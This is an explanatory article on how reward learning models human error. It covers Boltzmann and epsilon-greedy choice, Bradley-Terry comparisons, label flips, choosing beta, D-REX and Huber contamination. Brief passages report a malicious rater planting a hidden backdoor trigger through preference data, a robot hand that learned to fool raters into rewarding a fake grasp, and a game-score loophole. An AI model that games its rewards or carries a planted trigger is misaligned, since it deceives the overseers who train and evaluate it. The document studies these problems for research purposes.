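# Random noise and worst-case contamination as models of human error in learning values from people

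## Why a learner needs a model of human mistakes

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what people value from their actions and choices. The estimate is a *reward function*, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person values more. Engineers use reward learning when they cannot write the reward function themselves. They can easily write one for chess, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody has a formula for how pleasant a drive to work is or how helpful a chatbot's answer is, but people reveal something about both when they pick a route or prefer one answer to another.

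People also make mistakes, and a record of their behaviour does not show which actions were mistakes. A learner therefore needs an *error model*, an assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what that person's values recommend. Most methods assume that people are free of bias and rational apart from some noise, as Lindner (2023) notes in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*. Another approach, which goes back to Peter Huber's robust statistics, limits how much of the data can be bad without describing the bad data. Many human errors fit neither approach well, because they recur in the same direction without anyone intending harm.

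### Demonstrations and comparisons

The learner's data comes in two main forms. In a *demonstration*, a person carries out the task while the learner records what that person does in each situation. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS to track 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for twelve weeks and tried to infer what the drivers cared about from over 100,000 miles of driving. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the largest published application of this kind used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

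In a *comparison*, the person judges which of two attempts at a task is better, without performing the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot moving. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of answers was enough to teach the robot a backflip, which few people could have demonstrated. Chatbots learn from comparisons too. Raters choose between two responses, a reward model learns to score responses to match those choices, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

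The two forms are mathematically very similar. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats both as a choice from a set of options. The rater picks one of two clips, and the taxi driver picks one of all the available routes. In both cases, the person whose choices the learner observes is called the *demonstrator*.

A simpler program could skip values and copy the demonstrator's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Copying can be useful, but it reproduces the driver's mistakes and offers little guidance on roads the driver never took. A reward function does better on both counts if the learner gets it right. Ziebart and colleagues estimated how undesirable drivers find a left turn or a mile of local road, and those estimates apply to any street map. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of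 irrational agents*, add that a learner needs the reward function whenever it is supposed to outperform the people it learns from. To infer that function, the learner has to distinguish the driver's goals from the driver's mistakes.

### Asking which values make the behaviour likely

The usual method is *maximum likelihood*. For each candidate reward function, the learner calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be if the demonstrator had those values. It then chooses the candidate that makes the behaviour most probable.

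Suppose a driver goes to work ten times, seven times by the highway and three times by back streets. A learner compares two candidate reward functions, one that ranks the highway higher and one that ranks the back streets higher. Suppose the driver takes the better route four times out of five. If the highway is better, the record of trips has probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or about 0.0017. If the back streets are better, it has probability 0.2⁷ × 0.8³, or about 0.0000066. The first candidate makes the record 256 times more likely, so the learner concludes that the driver prefers the highway. Real systems use the same logic to search through far more candidates. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, adjusted weights on 22 features of a route until the recorded trips became as probable as possible.

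That conclusion depended on an error model, the assumption that the driver takes the better route four times out of five, which did not come from the ten trips. If we assumed one time out of five instead, the same trips would favour the back streets by the same factor of 256. If we assumed the driver always takes the better route, both candidates would give the record a probability of zero.

Early work assumed that people always choose the best option. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which introduced the problem under that name, set out to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Under that assumption, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must be worth at least as much as the rejected one. If someone picks A over B 999 times and B over A once, the only way to satisfy every constraint is to give A and B exactly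 the same value, which is also what the learner would conclude from an even split. A learner that requires a strict preference has no solution. Ziebart and colleagues found that such problems are common with imperfect demonstrations, where often no single reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. A reward function of all zeros always fits, but it is useless because it makes every behaviour optimal.

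People may make different choices in what looks like the same situation without anyone making a mistake. Rawat and Rust describe how economists explain this variation by assuming that each person knows something the observer does not, such as a passing mood or an errand on the way. Each choice is then optimal for the person and only looks random to the observer. Under standard assumptions, this account gives the same choice probabilities as the usual model of noisy choice, so a learner cannot tell from the choices alone whether someone made a mistake or had an unobserved reason.

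Assuming that people never err is too strict, but assuming nothing about their errors also fails. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into that person's policy, including the person's skill and biases. They prove that some planner connects any policy to any reward function, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the reward function is. A taxi driver who avoids traffic may dislike it, or may love it and be very bad at finding it. More observation does not help, because the result holds even when the learner knows the policy completely. The learner therefore needs some information about how people err that does not come from observing their behaviour.

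Inferring values from behaviour requires an assumption about how values produce behaviour, which the algorithm then inverts. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that the common assumptions all treat people as optimal or nearly so, while real behaviour is far more complicated. *Misspecification* is the mismatch between the error model a learner assumes and the process that produced the behaviour. Some misspecification is unavoidable with people, so the practical question is which mismatches cause serious errors in the inferred values.

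### Slips, bad data and bias

Some errors are slips, which don't favour either answer. A rater near the end of a long shift might mean to click on the left-hand answer but click on the right-hand one. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random, because people keep making some errors even when one clip is obviously better.

Other records are arbitrary or hostile. A familiar example is a competitor filling a restaurant's review page with one-star ratings. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a version for chatbots in which a malicious rater prefers harmful responses whenever a certain phrase appears, and so plants a hidden trigger in the trained model. They say it is unclear whether such attacks are feasible, though similar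 ones have worked with very few examples in a related kind of training. Records can also be arbitrary without malice, as when a broken logging script records every answer as "left". In both cases, the learner has no usable description of how the bad records came about.

Another kind of error is *systematic bias*, which recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, which runs past a donut shop. She prefers the café from a distance, but when she is a few steps from the donut shop, she goes in and eats there. Psychologists explain such reversals by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. The same pattern leads people to take $100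 now over $110 tomorrow, but to prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If Alice takes the same path tomorrow, she will probably eat at the donut shop again.

Alice's error differs from a random slip because it does not average out with repetition. When a person chooses between two options 1,000 times, chance alone moves the share of choices going to either one by about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error, for a share near one half). With 100,000 choices, this falls to about 0.16. A bias that shifts ten percent of the choices towards the donut shop shifts ten percent in both cases, and the larger sample only makes the learner more confident in a wrong number. Random slips also distort the shares, pulling them towards fifty-fifty and making a preference look weaker than it is. But a bias can push the better option's share below half, which uniformly random answers cannot do on average.

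Hiring more raters does not necessarily remove the effect of their mistakes. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue this for people who compare chatbot answers under stressful conditions. Errors that are independent and centred on the right answer average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even if no rater influences another. That stress shifts raters in this way is still a hypothesis, but the statistical argument holds for any shared bias. Casper and colleagues give a more plausible example, in which instructions to avoid harmful text led annotators to favour evasive answers.

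The harm a bias does also depends on its size, and a small bias can do less harm than a lot of noise. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a test in which a program learned to predict human ratings after researchers had corrupted some of them. The program still explained more than half of the variation when 30% of the ratings were randomly disturbed, but less than 40% when half were systematically distorted. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the two cases differ in both the share of bad ratings and the size of the errors. By contrast, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) ranks an annotator who always rates one step too high as less harmful than one who sometimes picks a label at random, because a rating that is off by one step still carries most of the information.

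Unlike the rival restaurateur, Alice isn't reacting to whoever is recording her route. She would stop at the donut shop even if nobody were watching. A saboteur puts errors where they do the learner the most damage and can change tactics when the learner's method changes. A bias doesn't adapt in this way, so the learner has a chance to describe it and correct for it. The pull of an immediate reward may also be present in every choice a person makes, whereas Huber's approach limits the bad data to some fraction of the total.

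Innocent errors by raters can produce behaviour that looks like deception. Casper and colleagues recount a case in which people watched flat images of a robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. The raters were honest but could not judge depth, so training steered the robot towards behaviour that they would mistakenly reward.

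### A thousand choices between A and B

One small example is enough to compare the different error models. A demonstrator faces the same choice 1,000 times. Option A pays off after a delay and option B pays off at once, much like the café up the road and the donut shop on the way. By the demonstrator's own values A is better by 1 unit:

r(A) − r(B) = 1

The learner does not know this. It must use an error model and a list of 1,000 entries, each A or B, to estimate the difference in value, or at least get its sign right. Only the difference matters here, because adding the same amount to the value of both options would not change any choice. The unit of value has no fixed size until an error model sets how often someone who values A one unit more than B will choose A.

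Random slips would scatter Bs through the list without any pattern. A saboteur with access to the file could overwrite a limited share of the entries, presumably by turning As into Bs. A demonstrator who undervalues delayed rewards would be tempted by B on all 1,000 occasions. Any of these could produce a list with 700 As, so the learner cannot tell from the count which one happened.

Three symbols describe the assumptions.

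| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β | rationality parameter | how reliably the demonstrator chooses better options; zero means random choice, infinity means perfect choice |
| η | random-choice rate | the share of occasions on which an otherwise perfect chooser picks uniformly at random |
| ε | contamination share | the largest fraction of the data that may be arbitrary |

Notation in the literature is less consistent. Most authors also write ε for the random-choice rate. Rawat and Rust use ε both for a rate of this kind and for the unobserved whims in the economists' account, and their β measures how much people discount the future. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), ε is the probability of a *label flip*, a recorded comparison in which the worse option is marked as preferred.

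η and ε need to be kept separate because the same percentage means different things in different error models. If a demonstrator would otherwise choose A every time, a random-choice rate of 10% produces about 50 wrong entries in 1,000, since half of the random picks are still A. A label-flip rate of 10% produces about 100, scattered by chance. A contamination share of 10% also allows about 100 bad entries, but they may all be wrong in the same direction, and an opponent may have chosen all of them.

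## Boltzmann-rational and epsilon-greedy choice

Two standard error models treat human mistakes as random. *Boltzmann-rational* people make more mistakes when the options are close in value, while *epsilon-greedy* people make mistakes equally often, however much is at stake.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

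P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b))

The sum runs over every option b, including a. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so all options are equally likely. As β grows, the best option's exponential outgrows the others, so the probability of choosing that option approaches 1. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the rule to work by Luce in 1959 and Ziebart in 2010. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes it as the most common model of human feedback in reward learning.

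An epsilon-greedy demonstrator facing n options picks the best one except on a share η of occasions, when the pick is uniformly random:

P(best option) = 1 − η + η/n

P(any other option) = η/n

The best option gets an extra η/n because a random pick sometimes lands on it.

In a demonstration, the value of an action depends partly on what follows it. An unpleasant left turn may lead to the fastest road, for example. The learner therefore replaces r(a) with the total reward the person can expect after taking that action, usually giving later rewards less weight. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard version, which calculates this total as if the person chose perfectly from the next step on, and then multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions. Taken literally, the formula describes a driver who may make a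 mistake at every junction but plans each turn as if they will make no more mistakes.

### Noise in how good an option looks

The Boltzmann rule has two well-known derivations. One of them starts from the economists' account, in which a person always picks whatever looks best at the time, for reasons that the learner can only partly see. The person compares totals of the form

β r(a) + g(a)

where g(a) is a fresh random number for each option. If these numbers are independent and follow the *Gumbel distribution*, the choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for extremes, such as the highest flood of the year. A Gumbel number falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

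The proof is short. Write u(a) for β r(a). For option a to win with a total of x, its own random number must equal x − u(a), and the random number of each rival b must fall below x − u(b). Multiplying the density of the one by the probabilities of the others gives

exp(u(a)) · exp(−x) · exp(−S exp(−x))

where S is the sum of exp(u(b)) over all options. The winning total could be any number, so the last step is to integrate over x. Everything after exp(u(a)) integrates to 1/S, which leaves exp(u(a))/S, the Boltzmann probability.

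In this derivation, β sets the size of the noise relative to the rewards. Dividing the totals by β does not change which is largest, so the person in effect compares r(a) + g(a)/β. A Gumbel number has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so at β = 1 the noise in each option is slightly larger than the 1-unit difference between A and B. At β = 10 the noise is a tenth as large.

Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden used the version with random noise in the 1970s to model how commuters travel. Little psychological evidence supports the choice of the Gumbel curve itself. Noise with an ordinary bell curve would give almost the same probabilities, but without the simple formula. The assumption that each option has its own independent noise matters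 much more than the shape of the curve.

### The most random behaviour with a given average reward

The other derivation, which Ziebart brought to reward learning, assumes that the learner knows nothing about how a person chooses except the average reward the choices earn. Many patterns of choice would fit that average. Under the principle of *maximum entropy*, the learner assumes the most random of them, where entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

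A person choosing among three options worth 2, 1 and 0 can average 1.5 in different ways. They might split evenly between the first two options, which has an entropy of 0.69, or choose the first option three times out of four and the third otherwise, which has an entropy of 0.56. Probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% give the highest entropy possible with that average, 0.90. Each step down in value divides the probability by 2.3, which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.83.

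The same thing happens with any set of values. To maximise entropy while the probabilities sum to 1 and the average reward stays fixed, one adds a multiplier for each constraint, λ and β, and sets the derivative for each option to zero:

−log p(a) − 1 + λ + β r(a) = 0

Maximizing entropy for a fixed average reward gives p(a) proportional to exp(β r(a)), where β is the Lagrange multiplier on the reward constraint. If two people face the same options and rewards, the one who gets more reward on average must have a higher β.

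In practice, the rewards are unknown, so the learner cannot fix their average. Ziebart and colleagues instead required their model to match the average features of the taxi drivers' routes, such as the amount of driving on each type of road. Each feature then gets its own multiplier, which the learner uses as the reward for that feature. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same approach and calls the result the least biased explanation of the data.

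Two arguments support choosing the most random, or maximum-entropy, pattern. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this choice commits the learner to as little as possible beyond the constraints. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if an adversary could pick the true pattern from all those that fit the data, guessing the maximum-entropy pattern would minimize the learner's expected prediction error, measured by the logarithm of the probability. This adversary is much weaker than one who edits the data, because the averages that the learner starts from are still correct.

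When chance affects the outcome of an action, the learner should use *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions, where each action may depend only on what has already happened. Ordinary entropy would also count the randomness of the traffic, so the model would favour routes simply because their traffic is unpredictable. *Reward Advancement* (2019) uses causal entropy and calculates an action's value by assuming that the person will keep choosing in the same random way. Bajgar and colleagues' formula assumes that later choices are perfect. The two agree for a single choice but can differ over a long journey.

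Maximum entropy is a rule for guessing cautiously from limited information, so it doesn't show that people choose this way. If a driver's mistakes follow a pattern that the averages don't capture, the model spreads those mistakes evenly over the alternatives.

### Comparisons as choices between two options

With only two options, the Boltzmann rule depends on nothing but the difference in value:

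P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Christiano and colleagues used it for their video clips, taking a clip's value to be the sum of the rewards at each moment. They compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a difference of 1 unit of value at β = 1 corresponds to about 174 points.

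The model is also the basis for most training of chatbots on human preferences. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that it underlies both the standard method, which trains a separate reward model, and Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative that doesn't need one. (In their formulas, β is the weight on a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, not the β used here.) The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of several answers. It treats a ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices, in which the rater picks the best answer, then the best of those remaining, and so on.

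Because the model gives every answer a single score, it can't represent preferences that go in a circle. A rater might prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its style and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores makes all three judgements more likely than not. Raheja and Pochhi report that real preferences contain such cycles, which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

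### What mistakes reveal about the strength of a preference

In the example of a thousand choices, A is better than B by 1 unit. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 chooses A 73.1% of the time, or about 731 times. The learner can recover the difference from these counts by taking the natural logarithm of 731/269, which is 1.00. If the demonstrator had chosen A 700 times, the learner would estimate a difference of 0.85.

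An epsilon-greedy demonstrator with η = 0.2 chooses at random a fifth of the time and gets half of those choices right, so its error rate is 10% however much the two options differ in value.

| Difference in value | Errors, Boltzmann with β = 1 | Errors, epsilon-greedy with η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.0% | 10% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 10% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10% |

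From a list with 900 As, the epsilon-greedy learner can therefore infer that A is better, but not by how much. A list with 700 As fits the model poorly, since η = 0.2 predicts about 900 As or about 100. Raising η to 0.6 would explain the list, but the learner still couldn't infer the size of the difference.

The size of a difference in value matters whenever values have to be combined. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes two friends who each have a favourite bar and may also want to meet. To predict where they will go, we have to measure their liking for a bar and their wish for company on the same scale. If one friend goes to the first bar 55% of the time, the Boltzmann rule implies that the first bar is worth about 0.2 units more to that friend than the second.

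These numbers depend on β. A difference of 1 with β = 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a difference of 2 with β = 0.5, so choices alone reveal only the product of β and the difference. They can still show that one preference is twice as strong as another if β is the same for both.

The Boltzmann learner gets this information by assuming that people make mistakes because the options are close. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* defends the rule because people do make more mistakes in hard comparisons. But if someone keeps choosing B for another reason, such as being unable to wait, the learner will misread that as a weak preference for A.

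### The cost of one careless click

The Boltzmann rule also makes the learner sensitive to careless mistakes in easy comparisons. For example, a rater might compare a clip of a robot walking with one of a robot falling down the stairs, and click on the wrong clip. If walking is better by 5 units and β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives this answer a probability of 0.0067.

Learners usually add the logarithms of such probabilities, measured in *nats*, because multiplying thousands of small numbers is impractical. Under the Boltzmann model, the wrong click lowers the correct reward function's total by 5.0 nats. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with η = 0.2, the click has a probability of 0.1 and lowers the total by 2.3 nats. If walking were better by 20 units, the Boltzmann reduction would rise to 20 nats and the epsilon-greedy reduction would stay at 2.3.

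The Boltzmann learner can reduce this penalty by lowering its estimate of how bad it is to fall down the stairs. Suppose raters make this comparison 100 times and one of them slips. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the difference in value is then the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6. If the true difference is 10 or 20, one careless click has made the learner underestimate it by more than half.

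Christiano and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2017 by combining the two error models. Their assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time changes the formula to

P(A over B) = 0.9 × (Bradley-Terry probability) + 0.05

The probability of a wrong answer now never falls below 5%, so one answer can lower the log-likelihood by at most 3.0 nats. A single wrong answer in 100 no longer limits the estimated difference, because a 5% error rate produces about five.

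However, the learner can't measure very strong preferences as precisely. With β = 1, the error rate is 5.6% for a difference of 5 and 5.0% for a difference of 10, and it would take thousands of answers to tell these rates apart. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a robot near the stairs, because avoiding a fall matters more than estimating exactly how bad it would be.

### Flipped labels

Sometimes the rater judges correctly but the record is wrong. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A, and let each answer flip with probability f. A record of A can come from someone who preferred A and whose answer survived, or from someone who preferred B and whose answer flipped:

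observed share = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = (1 − 2f)p + f

With p = 0.731 and f = 0.1, the observed share of As is 68.5%. A learner that ignores the flips would estimate a difference of 0.78 instead of 1. A learner that knows f can solve for p:

p = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

Subtracting one half from both sides of the first formula shows what flips do to the order of the options:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

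When f is below 0.5, the factor (1 − 2f) is positive, so an option that most people prefer also has most of the records. At f = 0.5 the records contain no information about which option people prefer, and above 0.5 the option that most people prefer has fewer than half of the records.

Dividing by (1 − 2f) to correct for flips magnifies chance variation along with the signal. At f = 0.4 the learner divides by 0.2, so sampling error grows fivefold and the learner needs about 25 times as many records to reach a given precision. The learner also has to know f, and can't work it out from a single pair of options. A list with 700 As fits p = 0.7 with no flips just as well as p = 0.75 with 10% flips. The learner can estimate f better from the error rate in very easy comparisons, where nearly all errors must be flips.

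With two options, choosing at random with probability η has the same effect as flipping the choice with probability η/2, so the formula also covers Christiano and colleagues' random answers, with f = 0.05.

All of this assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that 40% of the As turn into Bs while no Bs turn into As. The share of As falls from 73.1% to 43.9%, and the learner concludes that B is better. About 29% of the records are wrong, far fewer than the 50% needed to hide the order with two-way flips.

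Even two-way flips can badly impair learning when labels are scarce. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides simulated teachers for testing programs that learn from comparisons. A simulated teacher can draw an answer from the Boltzmann rule and then flip it with a fixed probability, as in the formula above. In the main tests, each teacher had only one flaw. One followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, another was perfect except that 10% of its answers were flipped, and a third gave too much weight to the end of a clip. PEBBLE and PrefPPO, the two leading methods of the time, often performed poorly with the first two teachers on tasks such as walking and pressing a button.

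Both methods struggled with the Boltzmann teacher even though their error model was essentially correct, since they assumed the Bradley-Terry model with the same β. Knowing how the noise works does not recover the information lost to it, and the methods had a limited number of answers to learn from. The simulated four-legged robot even learned better from a teacher who skipped some questions or declared ties than from one who always named a winner correctly.

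Later work tried to find the flipped labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares each label with the reward model's predictions. It keeps the labels that fit those predictions, drops doubtful ones and reverses those that contradict them most strongly. This method outperformed earlier ones on noisy labels. However, a poor reward model will reject good labels and then be trained on its own errors, so Cheng and colleagues pretrained theirs before any labels arrived.

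### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about the colour, so we would expect them to drive on 50% of trips and take each colour of bus on 25%. The Boltzmann rule instead assigns each of the three options a probability of one third, which raises the predicted share of bus trips from a half to two thirds.

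Luce's axiom explains why. The car and the red bus were equally likely before the blue bus arrived, so the axiom requires them to stay equally likely afterward. In the version with random noise, the error comes from giving each bus independent noise. A commuter who doesn't want to take the red bus this morning would feel the same about a blue one, but the model draws new noise for the blue bus, which adds another chance that a bus will seem better than the car.

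Under the Boltzmann model, the values a learner infers from demonstrations can depend on how the options are listed. Suppose a driver takes the highway half the time and each of ten nearly identical back-street routes 5% of the time. The highway is ten times as likely as any one of the other routes, so with β = 1 the learner concludes that it is better by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 units. If the engineer had listed the back streets as one route, the learner would have found no difference.

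Duplicates also affect epsilon-greedy choice, but less. With η = 0.2, adding a third option raises the error rate from 10% to 13.3%, and the rate can't exceed 20% however many duplicates are added. Comparisons between two clips largely avoid the problem because there are always two options. Economists often handle duplicates by modelling the choice in stages, first between car and bus and then between colours, but someone has to decide in advance which options belong together.

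### Choosing β

Most learners need an engineer to set β, and the true value is unknown. Bajgar and colleagues tested how much a wrong value matters. They picked four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behavior, and had a demonstrator with each value move around small grid-shaped worlds. They trained their learner on each demonstrator once for each of the four assumed values of β, and repeated everything with 30 random seeds. They scored the learner by comparing the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action.

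With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it underestimated the demonstrator's rationality, β. With more demonstrations, that advantage faded and using the correct β mattered more. Overall, it seemed safer to guess β slightly too low than too high. This is probably because a learner that assumes a high β treats every slip as strong evidence about values, while one that assumes a low β can dismiss slips as noise.

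Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show mathematically that a learner with the wrong β recovers the right reward function multiplied by a constant, the true β divided by the assumed one. The resulting loss is at most a fixed quantity times the square of that ratio's difference from 1. If the true β is 10% below the assumed one, the bound is 0.01 times the fixed quantity, and at 20% it is 0.04 times. Small errors in β therefore cause little loss, but more demonstrations will not remove them. The formula gives no reason to guess low on purpose, which fits with Bajgar and colleagues' finding that low guesses helped most when data was scarce.

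Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which action is best, so a program that always took the best action would behave the same as before. The number matters in the work of Villin and colleagues because their measure of success also gives credit for some randomness, so shrinking the rewards makes behaviour too random.

The scale also matters when a learner combines different kinds of data. *MAVRL* (2026), a method that learns from several types of feedback, uses one β for simulated demonstrations and another for simulated comparisons. If the ratio between them is wrong, the learner will give one source too much weight, and rescaling by a single constant cannot correct this.

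A fixed β also assumes that people are equally reliable in every choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers demonstrators who are still finding out what they like, and notes that the Boltzmann rule does not describe learning or exploration. Their early mistakes might come from wrong beliefs about the options, and those beliefs will change with experience. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for questions where bias is expected. Fitting a single β to a biased person's choices is riskier, because it treats the bias as noise.

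### Adding noise on purpose

Noise can also be a source of information. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) used it to train programs that outperformed their demonstrators. Their method, D-REX, copies a mediocre demonstrator's policy, then makes the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones, following the epsilon-greedy rule. For Atari games, they set the share of random actions to 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and had the copy play 20 times at each level.

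D-REX assumes that attempts with less noise are better, so nobody has to judge these attempts. It trains a reward function on the resulting ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula. Things that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, things that become more common are probably bad, and things that stay the same probably do not matter. Finally, D-REX trains a new program to maximise that reward function.

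The new program beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored about five times as high as the best demonstration in a simulated running task, but did worse than the demonstrator in Pong. Brown and colleagues reported the best of three training runs for each task, so these figures overstate the program's typical performance. Its huge score in the game Q\*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

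The demonstrators in this test were partly trained programs that did not yet play well. The method would probably do worse with a person whose mistakes are consistent. A copy trained on someone who always stops at the donut shop would always stop there too. Adding noise would make the copy stop there less often, so D-REX would rank trips that include the donut shop above trips that miss it, and would wrongly learn that donuts are part of the goal.

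### How random errors average out

Brown and colleagues mention that copying a demonstrator can give slightly better results than the demonstrator achieved, if the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly uniform. The correct action is then the most common one in each situation, because the mistakes are scattered among the others. Reward learning benefits from the same effect.

With 1,000 choices between A and B and β = 1, the estimated difference in value is typically off by about 0.07. With 100,000 choices, it is off by about 0.007. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of choices.

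The learner's decisions can improve even faster. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on the learned rewards shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, if the error model is right and the demonstrations cover the relevant situations. This is because, under their measure of success, the loss depends on the square of the error in the rewards, so halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter.

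A learner can identify the better of two options by counting choices, without knowing β, the random-choice rate or the flip rate. People choose the better option more than half the time for any β above zero, any random-choice rate below 100% and any flip rate below 50%. If they choose it 55% of the time, it has a 95% chance of being ahead after about 270 choices. At 51%, that takes about 6,800.

But if the rate at which the demonstrator chooses A settles at 49% because they find it hard to wait, a learner that assumes random noise must eventually conclude that B is better.

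## Huber contamination: a bounded share of data that may be anything

The Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy models give every possible mistake a probability. In 1964 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed describing only most of the data and putting a limit on the rest. Under his assumption, which statisticians now call *Huber contamination*, each record comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

The analyst has to describe P, the clean source, but Q can be any distribution. Each record comes from Q with probability ε, the contamination share, and otherwise from P, and the data don't show which records came from Q. In reward learning, P might be a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, while Q could be a saboteur, a broken logging script or a rater who answers without looking.

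Huber was working on an older problem, how to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements. Since Gauss, people had usually taken the average, which is the most precise method if the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Gauss had chosen that curve largely because it made the calculations easy. Around 1960, John Tukey drew attention to how poorly the average can perform when the errors depart slightly from it. Huber wanted methods that would still work well if a small share of the measurements contained gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point.

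### Random choice as a special case

Epsilon-greedy behaviour is Huber contamination in which P puts all its probability on the best option, Q is uniform over the options, and ε equals the random-choice rate η. The best of n options then has probability 1 − η + η/n, which is the epsilon-greedy formula. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time also fits, with a Boltzmann-rational P, a uniform Q and ε = 0.1.

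A learner that knows Q can correct for it, just as it can correct for label flips of known frequency. If 73.1% of the recorded choices are As, Christiano and colleagues' assumption implies that 75.7% of the clean choices are As. A learner with only Huber's assumption can't make this correction, because the bad records might be all As, all Bs or any mix of the two.

### What an adversary can see and change

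We can imagine that an adversary chooses the worst possible Q. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) notes that this adversary may know both the clean source and the learner's algorithm. However, the adversary must draw the bad records independently of each other, without seeing the clean ones. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) compares this to an adversary who can add a small fraction of data but can't remove any.

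The number of bad records varies by chance. With ε = 0.1, a list of 1,000 records contains about 100 bad ones, give or take 9 or 10. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, point out that there is a minuscule chance that most of the list is bad, which makes the expected worst-case error infinite when the quantity being estimated has no upper limit. One remedy is to fix the number of bad records in advance. According to Kotekal and Gao (2024), in *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference*, this version leads to the same conclusions about how quickly errors can shrink.

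*Strong contamination* gives the adversary more freedom than Huber's mixture does. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) uses a definition in which the adversary inspects the clean sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it with anything. A saboteur with access to the list of a thousand choices has this power. If the clean list contains 731 As and ε = 0.1, the saboteur can turn 100 of them into Bs, leaving 631. Under Huber's mixture, the bad records replace As and Bs alike, so about 658 As remain even if every bad record is a B.

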